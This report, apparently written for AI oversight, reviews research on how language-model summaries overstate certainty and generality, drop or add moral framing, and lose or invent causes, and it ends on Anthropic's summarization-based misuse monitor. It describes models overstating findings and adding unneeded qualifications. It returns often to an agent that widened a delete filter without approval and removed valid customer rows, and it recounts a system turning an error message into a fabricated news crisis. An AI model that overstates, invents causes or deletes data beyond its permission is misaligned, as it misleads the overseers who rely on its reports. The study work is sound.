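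Even so, readers notice the difference. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people rated scientific conclusions in different wordings. On a five-point scale of how widely a conclusion applies, they rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated the unqualified statements as applying more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. When asked how to report a typical positive result, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the unqualified version, which ChatGPT-5 chose 52% of the time.

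For oversight, a summary should usually be judged against the original. An investigator who reads a summary of an engineer's report needs to know what the engineer concluded and how firmly, even if a bolder conclusion would have been correct.

### The human baseline

For the 100 full articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. But those experts write for other doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might exaggerate more. The comparison also did not include Claude, whose summaries of abstracts stayed closest to the originals.

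*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested a different kind of source, a clinical consensus on knee rehabilitation, and found no clear gap between summaries by human experts and those by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. The summaries could not exceed 300 words, and each model wrote only one for each prompt and part of the document. Consensus statements of this kind consist largely of recommendations, so a model has fewer chances to turn a finding into advice.

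### Newer models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested more recent models for changes in certainty rather than scope. The models paraphrased 397 scientific findings or rewrote them as news. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each output with its source and judged which sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average view of human raters better than a typical individual rater's did.

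Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but the pattern varied by developer. When rewriting findings as news, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty in 49.9% of cases and lowered it in 19.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 31.7% and lowered it in 24.0%. GPT-5.4 lowered it more often than it raised it, by 31.0% to 15.1%. Human journalists writing about the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, although they had not been following the same instructions.

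Belem and colleagues also tested five smaller or older models on 500 whole abstracts, with tasks that included summarizing. The models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers have not checked this version of their measure as thoroughly against human judgment.

Two of their results conflict with the advice in the earlier study. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting a model's "temperature", which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, because this cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, a temperature of zero made changes in certainty more common, and most of the additional changes were increases. Explicit instructions backfired in the earlier study but helped here. Telling the models to preserve meaning, not to hallucinate and to keep the original certainty reduced the share of news rewrites with altered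 certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%, and the remaining increases and decreases roughly balanced.

An instruction may work better if the model has read the source. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports with citations. They collected evidence for and against each main conclusion from the documents the report cited, and an LLM judge scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. On one set of research questions, the judge found material overstatement in 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be somewhat high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement.

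Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the documents it cited and relied on search results for the rest. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. Neither the documents nor the instructions achieved as much alone. An overseer who receives a research summary should ask whether the model read the papers or only excerpts, because a qualification may appear only in the full text.

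A request for accuracy can also make a model too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. When asked to make the text hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. In paragraphs analysing results, it added 1.3 qualifications per 100 words that had no basis in the source text, compared with 0.04 in the originals. A request for scientific accuracy that did not mention review had most of the same effect, while a request to polish the text had almost none.

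Two doctoral students compared the revisions with the full papers. They found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. The task was revision rather than summarizing, and a user might welcome the corrections. In a record of someone else's conclusions, the same edits would hide that the author had overclaimed.

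### Correlations restated as causes

Peters and Chin-Yee list one example as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into a causal claim. A study of women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Women who exercise more may also differ in income or medical care, so the association alone doesn't show that exercise lowered the risk. Peters and Chin-Yee had no coding category for this error, so their study can't show how common it was.

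Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested whether models present correlations as causes. They gave three models 1,000 abstracts about correlations with no plausible causal link and asked for news headlines summarizing the findings. GPT-4o mini implied a cause in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 17.5%. An earlier study had found the same exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. One model's headline was "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast", which suggests that some of the errors may have been jokes. The models are also old, and a headline leaves little room for caveats.

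A fuller summary could include a statement that the evidence doesn't establish a cause, the specific obstacle (such as a missing control group), and a further test that could settle the question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) looks for these three elements in a careful answer.

Newer models rarely turned an association into a cause when they answered questions from medical guidelines. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, compared 7,049 claims from 14 models with the passages the models quoted in support. They classified only 12 as making this mistake. In 115 cases the model applied a statement to too broad a group, and in 293 it made a recommendation stronger, as when "should" becomes "must". Guidelines consist mainly of recommendations, so models have more chances to exaggerate advice than to misread a correlation. Still, a "must" can make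 a doctor's reasonable exception look like a breach of duty.

Sometimes the unsupported causal claim is already in the source. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) examined the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts from studies that observed people without assigning them a treatment. A classifier found causal claims in 31% of them. A summary could repeat such a claim accurately and still give the reader a causal conclusion that the study's design could not easily establish.

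The person asking for the summary can also introduce the error. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), an earlier version of the headline experiment, found that models, especially GPT-4o mini, were more likely to repeat a mistaken causal belief when the prompt included it. If an investigator mentions a suspected cause when requesting a summary, the summary could therefore present it as a finding.

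## Summaries of news: moral wording

News reports contain judgments as well as facts, and a summary can lose a judgment without getting any fact wrong. In 2002, the Japanese agency Kyodo News covered environmental groups' protest against a US climate change plan and quoted them as saying, "We cannot accept it by any means." Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) use this article as an example in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the groups wanted a few changes or rejected the plan outright.

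Journalists *frame* an event through what they emphasize and how they describe it. *Moral framing* presents the event as right or wrong. Liscio and colleagues assume that journalists choose morally charged words deliberately, both in their own sentences and in the quotations they select, so a summary should keep some of them. They tested how many of these words language models keep and whether a different prompt helps the models keep more.

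### What counts as a charged word

The test used 400 news articles collected in *EMONA* (Lei, Miah and colleagues, 2024). Annotators marked every word that referred to an event or action, about 45,000 in all, and decided whether the journalist or someone quoted judged that event morally. They found a moral judgment in 21% of cases and gave each judgment one of ten labels, such as "harm", "fairness" or "cheating".

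Two of the articles cover the same campaign advertisement by Rick Perry, then governor of Texas. In the left-leaning one, the advertisement "seems to contrast" Christianity with homosexuality, and the annotators labelled "contrast" as a judgment about cheating. In the right-leaning one, Perry says President Obama is waging a "war" on religion, which they labelled "degradation".

"Contrast" is hardly a charged word on its own, so annotators have to judge from context, and they often disagree. Corrected for chance, agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.79 out of 1 on which words referred to events but only 0.53 on which events carried a moral judgment. Software that looked for words on a standard list of moral terms scored only 32 out of 100 on F1, a measure lowered by both missed words and false alarms, while GPT-4 scored 60.

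### Five ways to ask for a summary

Liscio and colleagues set aside 60 of the articles for testing and had three open models, Llama 3 70B, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek R1, summarize each in up to 200 words. They compared five prompts:

- **Plain:** summarize the article.
- **Direct:** summarize it and preserve the author's moral framing.
- **List first:** list the morally framed words, then write a summary that keeps as many as possible.
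- **Classifier's list:** keep as many as possible of the words on a supplied list, which a smaller model, trained on the human annotations, had picked out.
- **Human list:** do the same with the words that the annotators had marked. This would be impractical in daily use, but it gives the other methods something to aim for.

Software counted how many of the annotated words remained in each summary and scored the summary's general quality. Llama 3 70B did best overall, so people judged only its summaries. Sixty-two crowd workers highlighted the passages in an article that they considered morally framed, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved each passage. Eight media and communication researchers rated whole summaries of 24 articles on the same scale and explained their ratings.

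| Prompt | Charged words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 3.76 |
| Direct | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 3.45 |
| List first | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Classifier's list | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 3.70 |
| Human list | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 3.72 |

The articles contained about 19 different charged words on average, so summaries from a plain request kept under a third of them, and summaries made with the human list kept just over half. Quality fell only slightly. The last column shows an automatic score that rates a summary using questions about the article, and only the direct prompt lowered it noticeably. Two other quality scores followed much the same pattern.

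Summaries based on the classifier's list were also longer, at 174 words against 153 for the plain prompt, which gave them more room for charged words. But length doesn't explain the whole gain, because they kept more charged words per 100 words of summary, about 5.0 compared with 3.8.

Readers noticed less of a difference than the word counts suggest. The crowd rated the classifier's list only a quarter of a point above the plain prompt. The human list kept more charged words than the classifier's list but did not score higher with either group. Liscio and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of words kept and the crowd's ratings. They suspect that a model given too many words to include may neglect the article's main points. The experts clearly preferred the other four prompts to the plain one, but with only 24 articles, the differences among those four could be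 due to chance.

### Quotations and added judgments

The experts' comments revealed problems that the word counts missed. Liscio and colleagues labeled the comments experts made when comparing a plain summary with another one, and 58% of the labels for the plain summary were for lost moral framing. One expert complained that a summary presented the view that a judge was wrong but didn't adequately present the other side. Another objected that a summary had turned speculation into fact, as often happens to research findings.

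Several experts praised summaries for keeping quotations or criticized them for leaving quotations out. Quotations made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the charged words. The articles had 4.3 quotations on average, and the plain summaries kept about one. Summaries from the three prompts that used word lists averaged between 3.3 and 4.0 quotations, but some of these were not faithful. In the Kyodo article, protesters called it "very regrettable" that the United States had taken "a negative stand". In one summary, they called the US plan a "regrettable" and "negative" stand.

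Some summaries also added judgments. An expert noticed that one called a revelation "a blow for the Trump campaign", which the article had not said. Added moral framing accounted for 23% of the labels for the list-first prompt and 14% for the direct prompt, but under 3% for the plain prompt and the classifier's list. The percentages are rough because they imply only 36 to 49 labels per prompt. Still, a model seems more likely to invent moral language when asked to preserve moral framing without being told where it is.

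Models can add a judgment without being asked to. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. For one article, a person wrote that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". Pastorino and Moosavi estimated that people used framing in about 53% of summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science, and many of the larger models exceeded both figures. But they compared the models' summaries with human ones, not with the original articles, so some of the framing they counted may have come from the articles.

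### Rewriting without shortening

A summary is bound to lose some moral wording because it has to be short. Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that don't require a model to cut anything, in *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*. They gave 12 small open models 20,980 texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news, and asked them to revise, rewrite or continue each one. A classifier scored each text from 0 to 1, before and after, on five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

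The *vertical shift* measures how much stronger or weaker the moral language became. It is the average change across the five scores, with extra weight for a score that crosses 0.5, the point at which the classifier would count that concern as present:

φ(x) = x + 0.5 × σ(10 × (x − 0.5))

vertical shift = average of [φ(score after) − φ(score before)]

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the score for care rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the others stay the same, the vertical shift is 0.09. An equal rise from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a shift of only 0.05.

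The *horizontal shift* measures whether the emphasis moved from one concern to another. The five concerns form ten pairs, and the shift is the share of pairs whose order flipped. The table gives the range across the 12 models when the prompt didn't mention morality.

| Task | Vertical shift | Horizontal shift |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | −0.03 to 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Rewrite | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
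| Continue | 0.22 to 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.31 |

Revising and rewriting barely changed the overall strength of the moral language but reordered up to a quarter of the pairs. Increases and decreases can cancel out in the vertical shift, and the horizontal shift counts a flip between two negligible scores as much as one between the two main themes. Greco and colleagues also kept only texts on which the classifier agreed exactly with human annotators. This excluded most of the texts that people had labelled as moral, so the results might differ for harder cases.

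In another test, Greco and colleagues told the models to make any moral content more explicit and to return the text unchanged if they found none. The vertical shift for revisions rose to between 0.18 and 0.85, and the models often added moral language to neutral texts despite the instruction. This fits what the news experts noticed about the direct and list-first prompts. In a smaller check, GPT-4o left neutral texts unchanged.

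Other research suggests that rewriting can change a text's position as well as its tone. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) describes a study in which models changed the direction of social media posts on contested topics even when prompted to preserve the meaning. According to The Next Web (2026), different models leaned the same way, for instance towards gun control and against the death penalty. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models that rewrote personal stories used fewer causal connectives, such as "because", even when instructed to keep the writer's voice.

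### Moral facts in plain words

For an overseer, charged words are only a proxy for the moral structure of a source. "The agent had been told to ask first" contains no charged words, but in the duplicate-records case it determines whether the deletion broke a rule. The annotators of the news articles looked for events that someone was judging, and a plainly written transcript may contain no judgments. A summary of such a transcript could omit the user's instruction without losing any word that Liscio and colleagues' method would count.

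A summary can also contain plenty of moral language but few moral facts. A manager who read "The agent recklessly wiped customer records and betrayed the user's trust" would learn that someone was angry, but not what the user had said, whether the agent asked first or how many rows it deleted. Without those facts, the manager could not check whether "recklessly" was fair.

Plain wording can still lead readers to blame someone. *Accident Report Interpretation* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2018) used a real report about a heavy tool that fell eight floors at a London construction site without injuring anyone. According to the report, there was "no lanyard on the tool and no drop mats in place", although the workers' own risk assessment had listed both precautions. That sentence contains no morally charged words, but one reader recommended "immediate dismissal of mechanical crew".

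Heraghty and colleagues gave 93 construction staff either this report or one of two alternatives, one analysing weaknesses in how the site operated and the other presenting each person's own account. Of the recommendations from readers of the original, 28% focused on the individuals involved, compared with 8% and 5% for the alternatives. Only readers of the original asked for punishment. The researchers acknowledge that the alternatives also included background facts missing from the original, so the experiment can't separate the effects of wording and content. It does show that three factual reports of one accident can lead readers to recommend very different remedies.

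Sometimes a charged word states the decisive fact. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people consider a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners much less moral than one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, while language models largely rated the two as equally moral. A summary that dropped "rightfully" or "wrongfully" to sound more neutral would remove the reason people judge the campaigns differently.

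The strength of a warning also matters. Suppose an engineer writes that releasing a product would be "dangerous", and a summary says the engineer "raised concerns". An investigator who reads only the summary may conclude that managers had little reason to stop the release. The news results are most relevant to oversight in cases like this, because part of what the managers knew was how strongly someone objected.

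### The case for neutral summaries

Overseers have good reasons to want less moral language in a summary. An overseer who reads that an agent acted "recklessly" gets a judgment before seeing the evidence, and that judgment may reflect the writer's bias. *NeuS* (2022) proposes removing framing by combining articles from across the political spectrum into one neutral summary. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission explains in *How to read a Commission report* that its reports do not ascribe blame but "do not shy from setting out what happened". Developers can apply the same principle to records of agents' actions.

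Loaded wording can affect medical decisions. AHRQ PSNet's *Do words matter?* (2018) describes a study in which medical students and junior doctors read a note about a simulated patient, written in either neutral or stigmatizing language. Those who read the neutral note viewed the patient more positively and treated the pain more aggressively.

Wording can also affect the judgments of models that read summaries. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that emotional content could reverse up to 20% of models' yes-or-no moral judgments, although more capable models were less affected. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from four families judged the severity of events differently when the framing of Chinese news headlines changed.

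Removing charged words does not guarantee neutrality, however. *Beyond Words*, a paper on teaching medical students to write notes, contrasts a patient who comes in "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The second version uses only ordinary words but casts doubt on the patient. A summary that says "the user states that they asked for confirmation" could make an overseer doubt the user in the same way.

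Asking a model to tone down its language may not work well either. When Greco and colleagues told models to weaken a particular moral concern while revising a text, the vertical shift ranged from −0.21 to 0.06, so some texts became slightly more moralized on average. Telling the models to strengthen the concern had a much larger effect, from 0.20 to 0.70. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four older models summarize 1,000 news interviews. Between 9% and 13% of the summaries turned a negative source neutral, and 7% to 9% turned a neutral source negative.

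Liscio and colleagues suggest showing readers a neutral summary alongside one that preserves the framing. For an incident review, it may be enough to state the facts plainly and attribute any judgment to whoever made it. "The customer called the deletion reckless" records the complaint without endorsing it. A quotation is better if it is long enough to check. Searching the Kyodo article for the individual words "regrettable" and "negative" would have found both, even though the summary garbled the sentence they came from.

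## Summaries of logs and incident reports: causes

An incident review has to establish what set a failure off, why it spread, and why nobody noticed it sooner. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) calls these the *trigger*, the *amplifier* and the *concealer*. The study covers 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through chat apps. In each incident, something had gone wrong while all the automated checks reported that the system was healthy.

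The duplicate-records case fits the same scheme. The failed test was the trigger. This small problem led to data loss because the agent could widen its filter and delete rows without anyone's approval. The final tests then passed, which made the loss harder to notice. "A failed test led to the loss of customer records" would be a true summary, but a manager couldn't use it to work out what to change.

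### An error retold as news

One of Wu's incidents began in a nightly job that used language models to look for common themes in about 290 saved notes. It unfolded in five steps:

1. A malformed character in text from the web made a program stop halfway through writing a request to a model.
2. The system rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed this message to the channel from which the job collected its results, so the job saved the error as if it were material from the notes.
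4. A model then looked for a theme in the saved material and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis did not exist.
5. The system sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

The malformed character triggered the failure, and the logging function amplified it. No check caught the error messages among the notes, and the digest seemed normal. Wu describes several repairs, but the decisive one was a tiny code change that sent error messages to a separate channel.

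A developer who knew only about the trigger might have filtered out that kind of character and left the logging function unchanged. The next error, whatever its cause, could then have become another news story. Wu reports that every failure that recurred during the study did so after a fix that dealt only with the trigger.

Wu calls this behaviour *fail-plausible* and counts four cases among the 22 incidents, but only two closely match a model turning an error into a story. In the second case, the system had saved an automated alert in the chat history. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for giving a program access to the whole disk. In the third case, the misleading text came from a simple script that filled a weekly review with leftover headings after the model had failed. In the fourth, a model read a list of real research papers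 and inferred that the owner's project must have released a new version.

People reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, some after weeks. These figures come from a single system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, ran the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification. The study also can't include failures that nobody has noticed.

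A cause can be lost before any model starts to summarize. In another incident, an evening digest failed two days in a row, and the owner received only the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The system had stopped using its main model provider, and daytime jobs had used up the backup provider's free quota. The backup provider's response explained this, but three pieces of software in turn passed on less and less of it, so even an accurate summary of the final alert would have left out the cause.

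### Stated and unstated causes

An engineer's report on a finished investigation usually states the cause, so a model summarizing it only has to keep that cause. A log contains evidence of what happened but often no explanation, so the model has to infer one. An early status message may contain neither evidence nor an explanation. If the model supplies a cause anyway, the reader can't tell whether it came from an engineer or from the model's general knowledge of how software fails.

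Two recent benchmarks test how well models infer causes. SLS-Bench gives models logs that contain the evidence, and CloudIR-Bench gives them descriptions from which researchers have removed the cause. Neither benchmark measures how often a model omits a cause that its source states.

### Reconstructing an incident from its log

Logs are difficult to summarize because the few lines that explain a failure may lie among thousands of routine ones. In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) add that messages from different services are mixed together and that failures can develop through long causal chains. Engineers therefore usually consult performance measurements, past incidents and the code as well.

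Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026), in *SLS-BENCH*, built their test from real incidents, because companies seldom publish the logs themselves. The researchers, who work at the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, made each of the 90 tasks in four steps:

1. They collected 289 public reports that engineers had written after failures, and a language model selected the 90 with enough detail to reconstruct events.
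2. GPT-5.2 turned each report into an *incident model*, which lists the parts of the system, the messages each part writes, and how those messages change before, during and after the trigger. Where a report left out technical details, GPT-5.2 filled them in.
3. GPT-5.2 wrote a program that follows the incident model and generates a log, with 56,000 lines on average.
4. GPT-5.2 also used the incident model to write a reference summary of about 2,400 words, limited to what a reader could work out from the log.

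GPT-5.2 also checked each product and sent back any that broke the rules. To test these checks, the researchers planted errors in finished products, and GPT-5.2 caught 98% of the errors.

One task comes from a 2016 outage at Buildkite, a company that runs automated software tests. Its database became overloaded, so the servers behind its website failed their health checks. The load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, stopped sending them traffic, and users saw error pages. The system tried to start replacement servers, but these had to fetch a version number from the website, which was down. The reference summary describes this chain and notes that the log does not record why the database became overloaded. More traffic, less capacity or a change in how the servers shared connections could explain it.

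A model under test gets the log, a tool for running code on it and a fixed set of instructions. It has to divide the incident into phases, cite evidence for each phase and give a diagnosis. It must also label its reasoning "highly likely", "moderately supported" or "speculative", based on its weakest step. An overseer could ask for the same labels in any incident summary.

Two LLM judges compare the result with the reference on seven points. Three of these concern the format, the description of the system, and the number and timing of the phases. The other four matter more for a judgment of conduct:

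- **Diagnosis:** does the summary identify the same core chain of faults?
- **Timeline progression:** does it describe the same changes from one phase to the next?
- **Support alignment:** does its evidence lead to the same conclusions?
- **Uncertainty:** does it express doubt where the reference does?

The judges then give an overall score from 0 to 1, where 0.75 means a good match with only minor problems. Iakovlev and colleagues tested 14 models, several at more than one level of reasoning effort. The table shows a selection.

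| Model | Overall score | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 0.73 | $1.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 0.61 | $1.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (high effort) | 0.61 | $0.37 |
| GLM-5 (best open-weight model) | 0.49 | $0.59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 | $0.25 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.06 | $0.02 |

The best models came close to the maximum for diagnosis (naming the chain of faults) but levelled off at 0.7 to 0.8 for timeline progression (describing how the symptoms developed) and support alignment (citing the evidence). GPT-5.4's worst-supported summaries mainly left out or misread the evidence the reference relied on. A manager who received one of these might get the right cause but would have trouble checking it.

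The near-perfect diagnoses probably overstate what these models could do with a company's own logs. A summary of the Buildkite outage can get a full score without explaining the overload, because the reference doesn't explain it either. The generated logs also cover only the parts of the system involved in the failure, so they contain fewer distractions than real ones.

Iakovlev and colleagues also ran five models on 51 problems from OpenRCA, a benchmark in which models use data from real systems to identify the time, location and reason of a failure. GPT-5.4 at low effort, which scored 0.67 on SLS-Bench, answered only 14% of the problems fully correctly. The two scores are not directly comparable, because OpenRCA requires exact answers and gives less credit for partly correct ones, but the gap is still a reason for caution.

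The judges never see the logs, but they seem to respond to meaning. They gave an average of 0.99 to reference summaries that a model had reworded without changing the meaning, and 0.17 to versions that kept most of the words but changed what happened. A person who checked 25 summaries against the logs ranked five models in the same order as the judges did, but was more lenient, giving GPT-5.4 at high effort 0.95 where the judges gave 0.63.

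### Naming the symptom and missing the cause

Scores based on shared words can favour a summary that names the wrong cause, as in the earlier example of the original and wider filters. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) found one reason this happens with incident reports. They collected 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed any sentences that revealed the cause or remedy from the summaries. GPT-4.1 condensed what was left, and eight models had to predict the cause from the title and the condensed text.

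Engineers often describe a root cause in the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The incident description given to the model already contains A. If the model repeats A and guesses B, much of its answer will match the engineers' wording even when the guess is wrong.

In one July 2022 incident, Google's customers couldn't attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The engineers blamed a configuration change in a load balancer. In the model's answer, the cause was the "backend service, API, or database", yet the answer scored well. The table uses simplified versions of these statements, plus an invented correct answer. It shows how many words each answer shares, in the same order, with the engineers' version.

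| Statement | Words shared, out of 11 | Words shared after "due to", out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers: "Customers could not upload files due to a load balancer change" | – | – |
| Wrong answer: "Customers could not upload files due to a database failure" | 8 | 1 |
| Correct answer: "A load balancer change blocked attachments" | 4 | 4 |

The wrong answer scores twice as high as the correct one if the whole sentence counts, but lower if only the part after "due to" counts. Scoring against a list of key facts, with the cause as a separate item, would also give credit to a correct answer in different words.

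Tran and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. For GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, the average score for root causes was between 78.8 and 82.0 out of 100 on every company's incidents. But annotators who read 375 of these models' predictions judged only 99 (26.4%) correct, a low rate that an organization looking only at the BERTScores would have missed. Just seven of the 99 were precise, and nearly all the others lacked details.

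The models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 cases, although Tran and colleagues had deliberately removed the cause. The task asked for a prediction, so a model that could answer "unknown" without penalty might guess less often. Annotators did not check GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, and stronger models have since appeared. But no model can reliably recover a cause from a text that contains neither the cause nor enough evidence for it.

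The cause given in a summary also affects who has to answer for an incident. Someone decided to change the load balancer's configuration, so a reviewer could ask who approved the change and whether anyone had tested it. A reviewer who read that a database had failed would have no reason to ask either question.

### A correct figure with the wrong explanation

A wrong cause is harder to spot when it comes with an accurate number. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of company reports in *LOOMSUM*. These reports often put figures in tables and explain them many pages away. One company had set aside money for bad loans and later reversed $10.8 million of the charge, which raised its 2020 net interest income from $51.4 million to $62.2 million. GPT-5 nano's summary gave the $10.8 million correctly but attributed it to "better-than-expected loan performance". The passages of the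 report quoted in *LOOMSUM* contain the figure but not this reason.

Sometimes a summary takes a figure and an explanation from the source but links them incorrectly. In the duplicate-records case, it is true that the agent deleted 412 rows and that a test had failed, but it is wrong to say "The agent deleted 412 rows because a test had failed." The agent would have deleted the real duplicates anyway, so the failed test explains only the deletion of valid rows. A reviewer who checked the number and the failed test separately would find support for each.

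Zhou and colleagues therefore give this kind of claim the lowest of three scores:

claim score = min(support for the figure, support for the explanation, support for the link)

If the figure and the explanation each score 1 and the link scores 0, the claim scores 0, whereas an average would give it 0.67. An LLM judge assigns the three scores. On 139 claims, its link scores correlated at 0.63 with human judgments, higher than two general measures of factual consistency. On one dataset, the method that scored highest on one of those general measures, with 95.3 out of 100, scored only 64.5 on the new measure.

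Their summarization method, LOOMSUM, has a model match figures with explanations before writing. Adding this step to a simpler version raised the new score by about 7 points on each of two sets of English reports. The complete method, which also plans the summary and imitates retrieved examples, beat the strongest competing method by only 1 to 2 points when both had the same examples.

Like other measures of faithfulness, the score doesn't count omissions. A separate measure gives credit for content from the human-written summary if the source supports it. LOOMSUM scored highest on this measure on both sets, but only about 18 out of 100. All the tests used financial reports, so it isn't known how often such errors occur in incident reviews.

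### When a causal account can be shortened

Every summary of a causal chain must skip or combine some steps. In *Causal DAG Summarization (Full Version)*, Zeng, Markakis and colleagues (2025) work out when this is safe for causal graphs, in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a possible cause to its effect. The arrows cannot form a loop, because nothing can be its own cause. Zeng and colleagues summarize a graph by merging nodes and keeping the arrows that connect the merged nodes to the rest of the graph.

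The causal facts in the duplicate-records case form a chain of four nodes:

failed test → wider filter → deleted rows → restore

Suppose a writer has room for only three. Merging "wider filter" and "deleted rows" into "filter error" gives an acceptable result:

failed test → filter error → restore

Merging "failed test" and "deleted rows" into "data problems" obscures the order of causes. The failed test led to the wider filter, which led to the deleted rows, so "data problems" becomes both a cause and an effect of the wider filter. A reader of "the agent widened its filter amid data problems" couldn't tell whether the agent was responding to the problems or causing them.

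Zeng and colleagues prove that merging two nodes creates a loop exactly when a path of arrows leads from one to the other through at least one other node. Someone writing an incident summary can avoid such loops by not putting an early event and a later one under the same label when a step between them falls outside it.

A merge that creates no loop can still lose information. The original chain has no arrow from "failed test" to "deleted rows", so the test could affect the rows only through the filter. Once "filter error" covers both the filter and the rows, a reader can no longer rule out a direct effect. The same is true of a direct effect of the filter on the restore. The merge is therefore equivalent to adding two arrows to the original graph:

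- failed test → deleted rows
- wider filter → restore

The extra arrows make the account vaguer but not false, because an arrow stands only for a possible influence. Removing an arrow is riskier, because a missing arrow means that one thing has no direct effect on another, which may be untrue. Zeng and colleagues therefore allow a summary to drop some of the original graph's claims that one thing is independent of another, but never to add new ones. They prove that analysts can still draw valid causal conclusions from such a summary, provided the original graph was sound.

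Finding the best summary of a given size is computationally hard, so their algorithm repeatedly merges the permitted pair of nodes that adds the fewest arrows. In one example, they reduced a 12-node graph of database performance to five nodes. An expert checking the original would have had to consider 66 pairs of variables. A general-purpose program for summarizing graphs also produced five nodes, but its summary contained loops, so nobody could use it to work out what caused what.

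The comparison with written summaries has limits. These graphs describe how variables behave across many cases, while an incident happens once. Omitting a sentence from a summary also isn't a claim that nothing else mattered, though a reader who thinks the summary is complete may take it as one.

The rules also protect only causal structure. They allow a merged label such as "filter error", which hides the agent's decision to widen the filter, so a reader might mistake the loss for an ordinary software fault. The algorithm by Zeng and colleagues lets users specify which nodes it may combine, so that unrelated variables stay apart. An organization could similarly require incident summaries to keep every decision separate from its effects. Even a very short summary would then state separately that "the agent widened its filter" and that "the wider filter deleted valid rows".

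## Summaries that decide what human reviewers read

A reviewer who doubts the summary of an incident can go back to the log. But a company that monitors a huge number of interactions has to choose which ones people review, and it may use summaries to make that choice. If a summary leaves out the harm, nobody has a reason to open the log.

Anthropic built such a system to watch for misuse of "computer use", a feature launched in October 2024 that lets its model Claude operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on websites. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained how the system works in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025).

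### From single interactions to a report on a user

The system has four steps:

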